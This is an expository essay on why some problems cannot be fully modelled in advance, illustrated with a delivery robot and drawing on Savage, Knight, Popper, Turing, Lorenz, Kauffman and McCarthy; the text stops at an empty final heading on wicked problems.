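# Problems that cannot be fully modelled in advance, and the design of machines that must face them

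## What it means to model a problem in advance

A model describes a problem using chosen variables, the values each can take, and the relations between them. Anyone who builds a machine to act without supervision has to write such a model, or have a learning procedure extract one from data, before the machine is put to use. Economists, statisticians, philosophers of science and computer scientists have all asked how much a model can capture, and their discussions tend to conflate two difficulties. A model may include a quantity whose value nobody can know beforehand, such as tomorrow's rainfall. It may also leave out something that matters, in which case the machine cannot represent any uncertainty about it.

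### A delivery robot with three variables

Suppose a firm wants a robot to carry parcels from a depot to nearby houses. Its engineers model the distance as short or long, the battery as full or low (30% of capacity), and the street as clear or blocked. These three variables give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, which form the state space, the set of all situations the model can represent.

The engineers then add relations. A short trip uses 20% of the battery, a long one uses 40%, and a detour round an obstacle uses another 20 points. The engineers take the frequencies from last year's records: 40% of trips were long, the battery was low on 30% of all trips, and the street was blocked on 10%. They assume that the three variables are independent of one another, so the probability of a state is the product of the probabilities of its three values. For a short trip with a low battery and a clear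 street, it is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.162.

The robot can either leave at once or charge for an hour first. The engineers score an on-time delivery at 10, a late delivery at 6, and a robot stuck in the road with a flat battery at −20.

| Distance | Battery | Street | Probability | Leave at once | Charge first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| short | full | clear | 0.378 | on time (10) | late (6) |
| short | full | blocked | 0.042 | on time (10) | late (6) |
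| short | low | clear | 0.162 | on time (10) | late (6) |
| short | low | blocked | 0.018 | stranded (−20) | late (6) |
| long | full | clear | 0.252 | on time (10) | late (6) |
| long | full | blocked | 0.028 | on time (10) | late (6) |
| long | low | clear | 0.108 | stranded (−20) | late (6) |
| long | low | blocked | 0.012 | stranded (−20) | late (6) |

The robot gets the distance from the order and the charge from its gauge, but it cannot see the street. Say the trip is short and the battery low. Two rows remain, in the ratio nine to one. Leaving at once is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7 and charging first is worth 6, so the robot leaves. (For a probability *p* of a blocked street, leaving is worth 10 − 30*p*, and charging becomes the better choice once *p* passes about 13%.)

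The American statistician Leonard Savage used this layout in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972), first published in 1954. His example was a cook with five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that might be rotten. He defined a state as a description of the world "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed", so what a state must include depends on which aspects count as relevant.

On some mornings the robot leaves with a low battery, meets a blocked street and gets stranded. The model already includes the chance of this happening, so the engineers have nothing to repair. Over 1,000 such trips they should expect about 100 strandings, and any count between roughly 80 and 120 would be normal.

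### Three ways to break the model

Now suppose that frost halves what the battery delivers. On a frosty morning, a reading of 30% carries the robot only as far as 15% would on a mild day, and even a short trip on a clear street needs 20%. The robot is stranded every time, but the probability in the model stays at one in ten because the model has no variable for frost. In Savage's terms, the engineers have picked a smaller world inside a larger one by neglecting a distinction. For example, a report that the one brown egg in a dozen is rotten leaves out whether each of the other eleven is good or rotten, so it covers 2¹¹ = 2,048 different states of the dozen. Similarly, each of the robot's eight states covers a mild version and a frosty one. Neglecting a distinction is harmless when it doesn't affect the outcome, as with the colour of the parcel.

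A model can also include a variable but omit one of its possible outcomes. The engineers used "blocked" to mean that something is in the way and the robot can drive round it. Suppose a water company digs a trench across the entire street. The software has only the labels "clear" and "blocked", so it files the trench under "blocked" and starts a detour, although there is no way round. A full battery does not help, even though every full-battery row in the table ends on time. The probabilities of "clear" and "blocked" already add up to 1, which leaves zero for the trench. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, multiplies the old probability by a factor, so the trench's probability stays at zero however much the robot drives. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* that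 Bayesian methods require somebody to define the space of hypotheses first.

The third fault is a wrong relation between variables that are all present. Suppose the battery runs low mostly on market days, when crowds block the streets and earlier detours have drained the charge. The chance of a blocked street is then 30% with a low battery and about 1.4% with a full one. The overall frequency of each variable still matches the records, since 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.014 is about 0.1, so an engineer who checks the variables one at a time will find no fault. But leaving at once on a short trip with a low battery is now worth 1 instead of 7, and the robot makes the worse choice every time. Lehman and colleagues trace the subprime mortgage crisis of 2007 in part to this kind of mistake, because the models excluded the possibility that many risky loans would default at the same time.

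Savage anticipated part of the problem. He wrote that if the cook does not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet, the table needs four states, one for each combination of whether the egg is rotten and whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelet. This remedy works for any relation, but only if somebody thinks to doubt it. It also makes the table grow quickly. Twenty yes-or-no doubts would turn the robot's eight states into more than eight million.

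The engineers can sometimes tell model error from bad luck afterwards. The market-day mistake produces about 300 strandings per 1,000 trips where they expected 100, and a few dozen trips will usually expose it. A trench that turns up once in several thousand trips gives them too few cases to count. Frost is harder to classify. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of lecture notes, splits a model's expected error into a part that a better model could remove and an irreducible part that comes from the data. For squared error, with a predicted probability *p* and a true probability *q*, the split is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). If frost comes on 5% of mornings, short trips with a low battery end in a stranding 14.5% of the time, and the two parts are 0.002 and 0.124. Nearly all the error looks irreducible, but *q* is the true probability *given the listed inputs*.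 Adding a thermometer lowers the irreducible part to 0.086, because some of the error that looked like chance came from leaving temperature off the list.

### Known and unknown unknowns

A known unknown is something that the model represents but whose value is uncertain, such as the state of the street. An unknown unknown is a variable, outcome or relation that matters but is missing from the model. US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld made the terms famous at a press briefing in February 2002, though people in defence procurement had used them since the 1960s. Combining the two distinctions gives four cases.

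| | The firm has the answer | The firm lacks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The engineers have the question** | Known known: the gauge reads 30% | Known unknown: is the street blocked today? |
| **The engineers lack the question** | Unknown known: the firm's van drivers know that frost drains batteries, and nobody asked them | Unknown unknown: nobody at the firm has ever thought about frost |

Writers fill the cells differently. Lehman and colleagues classify measurable risk as a known unknown. The economists Barth and Schreft (2025), in *Black Swans and Financial Stability*, count an event with a known probability as a known known, and keep "known unknown" for events that people can name but cannot put odds on. The robot's 10% chance of a blocked street is therefore a known unknown in the first paper and a known known in the second. Both groups use the last cell for events that nobody has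 conceived of.

An unknown unknown is always unknown to particular people, and others may know it well. The van drivers' knowledge of frost never reached the model, so the robot gets stranded just as it would if nobody had known. One conversation would have removed this unknown unknown for the engineers, and a team in northern Norway would have put temperature on its first list. The essayist Nassim Taleb, who popularised the term "black swan" for extreme and unforeseen events, made the same observation about the attacks of September 11, 2001, which did not surprise the people who planned them. Barth and Schreft want a definition free of this subjectivity, and propose that a black swan is an event that overturns the common understanding of what is possible, even if some individual had imagined it. That definition suits a financial regulator, but it still depends on an observer, which is now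 a community instead of a person.

### Risk, uncertainty and small worlds

The economist Frank Knight made a related distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), while trying to explain why firms in a competitive market make any profit. He described three ways of arriving at a probability. One can calculate the probability of each roll of a perfect die, but must count cases to find the probability that a building will catch fire. The third way is to estimate, as a manufacturer does when deciding whether to enlarge a factory, because the decision is so nearly unique that there is no adequate group of similar cases to count. Where counting works, firms can treat uncertainty as an ordinary expense. Champagne producers, for example, treat burst bottles as a fixed cost because the share that bursts is practically constant. Knight called measurable uncertainty "risk" and reserved "uncertainty"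 for the unmeasurable kind, which economists now call Knightian uncertainty.

The robot's 100 strandings per 1,000 trips resemble Knight's champagne bottles, because the firm knows the rate and can budget for a recovery van. Whether the city council will ban pavement robots next year is closer to his factory example. The firm can list both outcomes but has no sound basis for giving them probabilities. Knightian uncertainty can therefore exist even when every outcome is listed, although Lehman and colleagues use the term roughly as a synonym for unknown unknowns. Barth and Schreft point out that Knight never states whether the possible events are known under uncertainty, and seems to imply that they are. For risk, Knight says explicitly that the method works "if only all the alternative possibilities are known". A trench that nobody listed therefore undermines the firm's risk figures as well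 as its guesses. Knight also allowed for every gradation between the insurable fire and the unique decision. The economist Milton Friedman, like others since, denied that the distinction between risk and uncertainty was valid.

In Savage's theory, by contrast, a rational person attaches a probability to every state. In the theory's pure form, that person makes a single decision, a plan for every contingency of a whole life. Savage called that task "utterly ridiculous" and thought that nobody could plan even a picnic this way. Adopting one world large enough for all purposes, such as the entire history of the universe, does not help, because the description is vague and Savage doubted that anyone could make it precise. People instead confine their attention to a "small world", a problem cut down until they can look through all of it before acting. Savage could offer no general rule for making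 the cut and left it to judgment and experience.

The cut also hides uncertainty in the column of results. Savage imagines a man called Jones choosing between a sedan, a convertible and a thousand dollars. All three prizes seem certain, but the convertible's value depends on whether Jones gets a holiday in a warm place, falls ill or lives through a period of inflation. The robot's "on time (10)" likewise depends on someone being at home to receive the parcel.

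In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) argues that many later economists dropped the restriction to small worlds and treated Savage's method as the rational one everywhere. Binmore overstates the textual evidence a little, since Savage ridiculed planning a whole life in advance, not every use of the theory outside a small world. His main point still holds, because the axioms require only that a person's choices be consistent with one another, and consistent choices can rest on an inaccurate model. For example, the robot with the eight-row table is perfectly consistent on a frosty morning, even though its model is wrong.

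### Closed and open worlds

Whether a world is small or large depends on how much of it the decision-maker has taken into account. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017) describes a small world as one in which the structure of the situation is fully known. The terms "closed" and "open" describe the setting itself. A closed world has fixed rules and possibilities, whether or not the decision-maker knows them, while in an open world new kinds of things and events keep appearing. Chess is closed because its rules settle every legal position before the first move. A closed world can still be hard to plan for, and Savage gave both chess and a picnic as examples of things no human being could plan out completely.

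A robot's model of a street covers a fixed set of possibilities, but the street can present others. Machine learning programs have the same limit when they rely on what Valdenegro-Toro calls the closed set assumption. Under this assumption, a program that has learned to tell cats from dogs will label a picture of a fox as one or the other. Under the open set assumption, the program must also recognise when an input belongs to no class it has learned, and the number of such classes is unbounded. Lehman and colleagues argue that training on a wide range of tasks instead of one does not by itself remove the limit, because the researcher still has to specify the range.

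### Three meanings of "unpredictable by definition"

People who doubt that novel problems can be modelled beforehand often call them unpredictable by definition. The phrase covers three different claims.

Some problems cannot be modelled in advance because predicting the answer would require already having it. Lehman and colleagues quote the economists John Kay and Mervyn King: "To identify a probability of inventing the wheel is to invent the wheel." The philosopher Karl Popper based a general argument about the growth of knowledge on a similar idea. Kay and King's point rules out describing the invention in advance, but not making a vaguer forecast. A trader in a world without wheels could sensibly have bet that somebody would find an easier way to move grain.

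Another claim is that no procedure can compute the answer. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. This holds even though all the possible outcomes are known, since a program either stops or runs for ever. The claim that someone does not know the result of a calculation is much weaker. A person may have no idea what the ten-thousandth digit of π is, but as Savage remarks of such cases, logic alone would in principle supply it.

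The remaining claim is that the event lies outside the model's list of possibilities. Frost is unpredictable in this sense for the robot, relative to its model, even though the weather service may have forecast it days earlier. Adding a variable for frost fixes that case, but adding variables would not give anyone a method for Turing's problem. A designer's failure to list something is therefore not evidence that nobody could have foreseen it, and Turing's proof does not show that any street contains an uncomputable obstacle.

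## Why some futures cannot be computed beforehand

The robot's engineers left out frost, and a better model would have included it. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described the extreme case, an intellect that knew every law of nature and the position and motion of every particle at one moment. He held that nothing in the future would be uncertain to it. Twentieth-century writers challenged this idea in three ways. Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict what people will later discover. Alan Turing's work on programs implied that some questions about a perfectly known system have no general method of solution. The American meteorologist Edward Lorenz found that tiny errors in measuring the present can ruin a weather forecast within weeks. These arguments rule out different kinds of prediction, and each leaves much that people can still predict.

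### Popper's five steps

Popper's target was what he called historicism, the belief that a science of history can find laws or patterns and use them to foretell how societies will develop. His main example was Karl Marx's forecast that capitalism would give way to socialism. Popper put his refutation into five steps in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, and McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, goes through them one by one. In substance they are:

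1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history to match theoretical physics.
5. The basic aim of historicism is therefore mistaken, and historicism collapses.

What people learn after a forecast is made can prove it wrong. Thomas Malthus forecast mass starvation from the farming knowledge of his day, and could not allow for what people would later learn about growing food. McDonough points out that Marx's books added to what capitalists knew, and so helped them head off the revolution he predicted.

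The third step needs a qualification, because some developments depend very little on new knowledge. This year's births, for example, largely determine how many people will turn eighteen in eighteen years. Popper accepted this, and in the same preface he limited his conclusion to developments that new knowledge may influence. He also allowed that economists can predict what will happen under stated conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes how he contrasted societies with the solar system. Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally because the solar system is isolated and repeats its motions, whereas a modern society is not isolated and does not repeat itself. Popper also accused historicists of mistaking trends for laws, since a trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it.

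The argument depends mostly on the second step. Popper's short defence was that if knowledge grows at all, people cannot know today what they will know only tomorrow. He found this convincing but admitted that it was not a logical proof. Kay and King's remark about the wheel resembles a story in *After Virtue* (1981) by the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, in which a Stone Age man predicts the wheel, has to explain what it is, and so invents it. Kay (2016) gives a modern version in *Radical uncertainty*, arguing that if someone had described a smartphone to Milton Friedman in 1976, Friedman would not have understood it, let alone put a probability on its invention.

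The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3* summarises the sources of unpredictability in human affairs that MacIntyre identified besides invention. People cannot foresee some of their own decisions, social life resembles a game in which each player responds to the others, and trivial accidents can change an outcome. He still thought that people can and must make modest predictions to plan their lives.

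### Predicting a discovery without its content

The wheel story concerns the content of a discovery, not its date, rate of arrival or effects. Since the 1970s the price of solar panels has fallen by roughly a fifth with every doubling of total production. Someone who extended that pattern in 1990 could have forecast cheap panels without knowing any of the improvements that would make them cheap. Popper would have called the pattern a trend and warned that it might stop. His warning is fair, but an energy company choosing what to build needs a forecast that beats guessing, and a trend can supply one.

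Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions a similar case, the people who foresaw television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to build a set. Its main objection is that Popper defines future knowledge as knowledge that people lack now. It follows trivially that they lack it, but not that any such knowledge will ever arrive. The article treats that as a good bet, given how often the past has surprised people. Popper could reply that he wrote "if" knowledge grows. But then the claim that it will grow rests on experience, and his conclusion about history no longer holds for the "strictly logical reasons" he claimed.

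The article also argues that we can know some future events, perhaps including the end of capitalism, while being ignorant of others. This is logically correct, but a Marxist whose forecast is meant to hold whatever people discover must still explain why no discovery could prove it wrong. Malthus had no such explanation for his own forecast.

The discovery of Neptune makes it harder to say what counts as predicting knowledge. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier calculated from the irregular orbit of Uranus where an unseen planet should be, and in 1846 Johann Galle found it close to the place Le Verrier had given. One could say they predicted future knowledge, but a defender of Popper would say they already had the knowledge and Galle confirmed it. On that reading, Popper's argument covers only discoveries whose content nobody has yet guessed, which includes the wheel and the smartphone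 but excludes many ordinary advances in science.

People can describe an epidemic before it happens, unlike an invention. In a later article also called *Radical uncertainty*, Kay recalls that his book with Mervyn King, published in March 2020, had warned of an epidemic from a virus that did not yet exist. But he thinks it makes no sense to ask how probable an outbreak in Wuhan in December 2019 was. He also finds it narrow and uninteresting when forecasters answer only questions precise enough to score, such as how many Syrian refugees will land in Europe in a given year. That number matters, though, to an official who has to find beds for the refugees.

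### Whether a different predictor could succeed

Popper offered a proof of the second step, meant to show that no predictor, human or mechanical, can use scientific methods to predict its own future results. Takács, in an article on the paradox of predictability, traces the proof to papers from 1950 in which Popper drew on the logician Kurt Gödel. The full version appeared in *The Open Universe* in 1982.

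Wolpert (2007) gives a later proof of the same kind in *Physical limits of inference*. He describes any device for observing or predicting in terms of a setting that somebody chooses and a yes-or-no answer. The device can infer a quantity if, for every yes-or-no question about that quantity, some setting guarantees the right answer. Suppose the quantity is the device's own answer, and the question is whether that answer will be "no". If the device answers "yes", it is wrong because its answer was not "no", and if it answers "no", it is wrong because its answer was "no". No setting can guarantee the right answer, so the device cannot infer its own answer.

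The proof does not rely on chaos or quantum mechanics. Wolpert's later *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) adds that it holds even if the universe has a finite number of states and the device is more powerful than any ordinary computer. According to Wolpert's earlier *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I*, it also holds if someone gives the computer the correct answer along with the question. That paper describes its result as a proof that no computer can predict the future faster than it occurs. The theorem rules out only a computer that is right about everything anyone could ask it, so weather services can still finish tomorrow's forecast today. The question that defeats such a computer can be about the computer's own answer, which a delivery robot never has to predict.

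One device may still be able to predict another, but Wolpert's 2017 paper shows that two devices cannot both predict each other if people can choose their settings independently. If device A is set to repeat B's answer and B is set to give the opposite of A's, then A is right only if the answers agree and B is right only if they differ, so they cannot both be right.

Popper extended his conclusion to whole societies, which he treated as large predictors made up of smaller ones. The argument would not apply to an outside observer that kept its forecasts private, but human forecasters live inside the society and publish. Herbert Simon, an American social scientist, showed in 1954 that a published forecast can still be correct, because a pollster can often allow for the way voters react. Suppose some of a candidate's supporters stay at home when victory looks safe, so that the candidate's share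 of the vote is 70% minus three-tenths of whatever share the poll announces. Announcing 60% would produce 52%, but announcing about 53.8% would produce about the same share as announced. This remedy does not work for Wolpert's question, because there is no value between "yes" and "no".

### Turing's proof and Moore's particle

Turing's halting proof turns on the same kind of self-defeating question. In its usual modern form it goes like this:

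1. Suppose somebody has written a program H. Given the text of any program and any input, H always reports correctly whether that program will eventually stop on that input.
2. Use H to write another program, D. Given the text of a program, D first uses H to check whether that program stops when its input is its own text. If H reports that it stops, D goes into an endless loop. If H reports that it runs for ever, D stops.
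3. Give D its own text as input. If H reports that D stops, D loops for ever. If H reports that D loops for ever, D stops.
4. H is wrong either way, so nobody can have written it.

If a program eventually stops, running it for long enough will show that it does. But while a program is still running, no general method can determine whether it will run forever or just needs more time.

The proof rules out a single procedure that works for every program, but it may still be easy to tell whether a particular program stops. One that counts down from ten to zero clearly does. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the question for an entire class of small programs, the roughly 16.7 trillion Turing machines with five internal states and two symbols, starting from a blank tape. Of those that stop, the slowest takes 47,176,870 steps.

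The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A computer with *n* bits of memory has only 2ⁿ possible states. If it runs for more than 2ⁿ steps without new input, it has returned to an earlier state and will loop forever. In principle, then, somebody could find out whether any real machine will stop by waiting that long, but the wait would be hopelessly long, since even 300 bits give more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

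Turing's theorem concerns programs, but it can also apply to physical objects. In 1990 the American physicist Cristopher Moore described a single particle, moving through a three-dimensional landscape of forces, whose motion can carry out the steps of any program. The digits of the particle's position serve as the program's memory. For example, multiplying the position 0.3752 by ten and dropping the whole number gives 0.752, which moves every digit one place to the left, much as a Turing machine moves its tape. Suitably shaped forces produce such moves by stretching and folding the particle's path. The particle enters a certain region exactly when the program stops, so no general method can determine whether it ever will, even if its starting position is known exactly.

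Moore's particle, however, needs a position specified to infinitely many digits, and in a real particle heat would turn all but the first few into noise. The question is also whether the particle will ever reach a given region, with no time limit. Its position after a thousand steps can be found by simulating those steps. Engineers mostly ask questions with a deadline, such as whether a robot will reach the house by five o'clock. Turing's theorem does not prevent a computer from answering these, though the calculation may take too long to be useful.

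### Lorenz and the forecast horizon

Exact knowledge of the starting point would not help with Moore's particle. With chaos it would, but nobody ever has it.

Lorenz came across the problem in 1961, while repeating part of a simplified weather simulation. To save time he started from the middle of an earlier run and typed in the numbers from a printout. The printout gave three decimal places and the computer had worked with six, so one value went in as 0.506 instead of 0.506127. The new run followed the old one for a while, but the gap between them doubled roughly every four simulated days until, in the second month, the two runs no longer resembled each other.

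If an error starts at *e* and doubles every *d* days, it will have grown to *e* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* days. Let *D* be the largest error that a forecaster can tolerate. The forecast stays useful until the error reaches *D*, which happens at the horizon

*T* = *d* log₂(*D*/*e*).

Lorenz's accident is consistent with a doubling time of four days. The rounding error was about one four-thousandth of the value it affected, so it needed 12 doublings to become as large as the value itself. That would take 48 days, which does fall in the second month.

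Now suppose that errors in a temperature forecast double every two days, and that the forecast is useless once it is 8 degrees out.

| Error at the start | Horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 degree | 6 days |
| 0.1 degrees | 12.6 days |
| 0.01 degrees | 19.3 days |
| 0.001 degrees | 25.9 days |

Knowing the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by about 20 days, because the error doubles every two days and a thousand is almost exactly ten doublings. Another thousandfold improvement would add only another 20 days. Tolerating more error also helps little, since raising the limit from 8 degrees to 16 adds only two days.

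Popper used the same kind of instability to argue against Laplace, citing a result of the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard. The biologist John Maynard Smith, reviewing *The Open Universe* in the London Review of Books, explains that Popper thought it impossible to say how accurately one must know the present in order to know the future to a given accuracy. For a fixed date, however, the formula gives the accuracy needed. If errors double every two days, a forecast 40 days ahead needs a starting error about a million times smaller than the final error one will accept. Popper's argument is stronger when there is no fixed date. Whether a moving body will *ever* escape to infinity may depend so delicately on its starting direction that no finite precision is enough to predict it.

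Chaos limits forecasts of a system's exact state far more than forecasts of its averages. Nobody can predict a year ahead whether it will rain in Oslo on a particular day in July, but anyone can predict that July will be warmer than January, because that depends on the height of the sun and hardly at all on today's winds.

### Why better measurements may stop helping

In 1969, Lorenz gave a reason to doubt that better measurements could extend weather forecasts indefinitely, even though the formula alone would allow it. The atmosphere contains motions of every size, and errors in the smaller ones grow faster. A mistake about one cloud spreads within hours to the storm around it, and then to larger weather systems. Finer measurements remove the larger errors, but the errors that remain are the ones that grow fastest.

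This can drastically shorten the forecast horizon. In the standard theory of turbulence, motions half as large last about 0.63 times as long. Suppose a forecasting service gains two days of forecast by halving the size of the smallest feature it can observe. The next halving adds 1.26 days, the one after that 0.79, and so on. The whole endless series adds up to 2/(1 − 0.63), or about 5.4 days, and no number of further instruments will add more. In the simple formula, by comparison, ten halvings of the error added 20 days and the next ten would add 20 more.

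Lorenz estimated that forecasters could predict individual clouds about an hour ahead, the highs and lows of the weather map a few days ahead, and the largest patterns a few weeks ahead. But if small motions carry little enough energy, the times errors take to spread from each scale to the next larger one no longer have a finite sum, and the limit disappears. His result is therefore an estimate about Earth's atmosphere and is far less certain than Turing's theorem.

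AI models trained on decades of past weather give researchers a new way to test how far ahead weather can be forecast. Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting conditions of 2020 forecasts by GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, until the forecasts fitted the weather that followed. The adjusted forecasts kept some skill beyond 30 days, about twice the usual estimate of the limit. No forecaster could have made these adjustments at the time, since they depended on the later weather. Tobias Selz and George Craig had also found in 2023 that another AI model, Pangu-Weather, fails to reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors. If GraphCast has the same fault, the 30-day result may reflect the model rather than the atmosphere.

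The practical gains are less in doubt. AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) that Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts as good, on average, as earlier models' two-day forecasts. If errors double every two days, gaining a day amounts to cutting the error by 29%. Three days is still within the range that Lorenz allowed for forecasting weather systems. The improvement therefore suggests that earlier models contained a good deal of avoidable model error, but it is little evidence of where the final limit lies.

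### Sunstein on planning with AI

The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* describes a working paper by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Sunstein argues that AI cannot predict outcomes that depend on too many variables, such as the toss of a coin. He expects it to do even worse with complex systems, whose parts influence one another. Here he follows the economist Friedrich Hayek, who wrote in 1964 of the "actual impossibility" of predicting what such systems will do. One of Sunstein's examples is romantic attraction, because whether two people fall for each other may depend on that morning's weather as well as on their childhoods. He disagrees with the scholars and policymakers who now argue that AI could give state planners the information their predecessors lacked.

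A coin toss is a weak example of a future that cannot be computed beforehand. In 2007, Persi Diaconis and colleagues described a machine that tosses a coin so regularly that it always lands the same way up. When a person tosses the coin, the outcome is hard to predict only because the forecaster has no measurements of the thumb's motion.

Sunstein has better evidence about families. In a 2017 competition, 160 teams received thousands of facts about children from birth to age nine, many of them with unmarried parents, and tried to predict how the families would be doing when the children were fifteen. Sunstein describes the results as "only slightly better" than chance. In 2020 the organisers, Matthew Salganik and colleagues, instead compared the best entries with a simple statistical model that used four variables, and reported that the entries did only slightly better. The best entries explained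 about a fifth of the variation in school grades and about 5% of the variation in evictions. Machine learning has improved enormously since 2017, so these results don't show how well a current system could do with the same files. But if the files leave out what determined how a family fared, a better system cannot recover it from them.

Sunstein rightly treats this as an argument from missing data. He concedes that an AI that knew "everything about everything" might predict even the most complex events, and that a well-trained AI could give an accurate range of probabilities for an outcome. But he expects some of those ranges to stay wide however much AI improves.

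Wide uncertainty about each individual does little harm to many kinds of planning. A housing department needs to know how many families will lose their homes, and it can often estimate that without knowing which ones, just as Knight's champagne producers budgeted for burst bottles. Planning over decades is different because new knowledge changes what there is to plan. A planner in 1976 with perfect data on every household could have forecast the demand for telephone lines for some years ahead, but would not have included smartphones in the plan. Popper drew the same conclusion about long-term planning, and recommended reforms that pursue one goal at a time so that people can notice unexpected effects and correct them.

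## Why the possibilities in an open world cannot be listed

Turing's theorem and Lorenz's forecasts both start from a known set of possible outcomes. The American theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman argues that evolution is different, because nobody can list beforehand what could happen, let alone predict what will. He and his colleagues call such a process "unprestatable". Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, ask whether AI is also unprestatable or merely unpredictable. If the argument holds for streets as well as for living things, the delivery robot's engineers could never finish their list of variables.

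Two other arguments reach a similar conclusion without any biology. One comes from early research on artificial intelligence and the other from city planning.

### How physicists fix the possibilities first

Before calculating anything, a physicist chooses the quantities that describe a system. Every combination of their values is a point in the system's phase space, the physicist's term for a state space. Kauffman (2013), in *Beyond Reductionism Twice*, gives the example of seven balls on a billiard table. On a flat table, each ball needs two numbers for its position and two for its momentum, so 28 numbers describe all seven balls. The cushions limit the positions. Newton's laws then determine a path through this 28-dimensional space, and the path never leaves the space, even if it is hard to predict.

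Physicists had to invent these spaces. According to *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (Longo, Montévil and Kauffman, 2012), they first studied how things move, then looked for quantities that stay constant, and built the spaces from those quantities. The physicists who first studied gases chose pressure, volume and temperature, and ignored the particles. Physicists can work with a space even when they don't know how many dimensions it needs. If particles enter and leave a container, the number of dimensions changes, but every new particle is of a known kind, so physicists can treat the number of particles as another variable.

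### The swim bladder and the adjacent possible

Longo and colleagues take the relevant quantities in evolution to be organs, functions and ways of living, because natural selection acts on these. They argue that this list keeps growing in ways nobody can state in advance.

Their main example is the swim bladder, a sac of gas that stops many fish from sinking. Biologists think it evolved from the lungs of early air-breathing fish. In Kauffman's simplified account, water entered some lungs, leaving a sac of air and water, and natural selection then favoured fish that floated better because of it. The sac had always affected how the fish floated, but only as a side effect. Kauffman defines a part's function as whatever it does that helps keep the whole organism going, so a heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping sound. The sac's effect on floating became a function once it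 helped fish survive. A biologist describing the later evolution of these fish needs a variable for buoyancy control that wasn't needed to describe their ancestors.

The "adjacent possible" is Kauffman's term for the things that could arise next from what exists now. His *Physics and Five Problems in the Philosophy of Mind* (2009) introduces the idea with chemistry, where the adjacent possible of a mixture is the new kinds of molecule that its present molecules could form. Swim bladders were in the adjacent possible once there were fish with lungs, but not while all life was single-celled. Once fish had swim bladders, a worm or bacterium could evolve to live inside one. Natural selection did not favour the bladder for housing worms, and the worm may never appear. Longo and colleagues therefore write that the bladder "enables" the worm instead of causing it.

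They then argue that nobody could name every existing human feature that might take on a new function in the next three million years, because nobody could list all the environments in which people might live, or know that the list was complete. Without knowing the variables, nobody can write equations for evolution, and they conclude that no law determines its course. *Physics and Five Problems in the Philosophy of Mind* adds that nobody can assign probabilities either, because, unlike with a coin toss, the set of possible outcomes is unknown.

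The point about probability is too strong for broad outcomes. Flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, and Longo and colleagues themselves mention that octopus eyes closely resemble vertebrate eyes. A biologist who knew of the first three flying groups could reasonably have expected a fourth without a list of every possible organ. But past cases are of little help in predicting a function that arises for the first time.

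### The conditions for starting a car

Even a familiar action can depend on endless conditions. The American computer scientist John McCarthy called this the qualification problem in *Circumscription* (1980). He wanted to give programs common sense by expressing what people know in sentences of logic. But crossing a river in a rowboat, for example, requires oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and the right size for each other, and however many conditions the programmer adds, somebody can always think of another.

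Starting a petrol car is no easier to write down. It starts when the driver turns the key, provided that:

1. the battery has enough charge;
2. the battery cables are tight and free of corrosion;
3. the starter motor works;
4. there is fuel in the tank;
5. the fuel is petrol and not diesel;
6. the fuel pump runs;
7. no ice or dirt blocks the fuel line;
8. the spark plugs produce a spark;
9. air can get through the filter;
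10. nothing blocks the exhaust pipe;
11. the car is in neutral or park;
12. the anti-theft system recognises the key.

The list leaves out rats chewing through the wiring and a thief taking the engine. Its items also have exceptions. An old car with a manual gearbox can start with a battery too weak to turn the starter if the car is already rolling downhill. So the first condition needs its own list of exceptions, and those exceptions may have exceptions too.

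McCarthy's remedy was to write a single rule: the boat can cross the river unless something prevents it. He then added a way of assuming that the only obstacles are those that follow from the known facts. For the car, let P(x) mean that x prevents it from starting, and let A(P) stand for everything the program knows. For any property Φ that the programmer cares to try, the program may assume:

if A(Φ) is true and everything with property Φ also has property P, then everything with property P has property Φ.

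In other words, the program assumes that the only obstacles are those the known facts require. When the facts mention no obstacle, Φ can be a property that nothing has, and it follows that the car will start. If someone adds that the battery is flat and that flat batteries prevent starting, the smallest set of obstacles contains the battery, and the program withdraws its conclusion. Ordinary logic doesn't allow this, because a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when someone adds more.

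McCarthy illustrated the idea with the old puzzle of taking three missionaries and three cannibals across a river in a boat for two. He imagined a listener who proposes using a bridge half a mile upstream, then a helicopter, and then objects that a sea monster might swallow the boat. McCarthy thought that a puzzle-solver may assume nothing exists beyond what the puzzle mentions, but that someone at a real river should treat this assumption as a hypothesis. He also doubted that probabilities would help, because people think of the ordinary crossing before they consider bridges or monsters, so they don't yet have a set of cases to assign probabilities to.

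His rule improves on the list because the word "something" covers obstacles that nobody has thought of. But it doesn't help anyone notice them. A robot with no thermometer and no rule about frost would find no obstacle among its facts, conclude that its battery was fine, and set off.

### Wicked problems in planning

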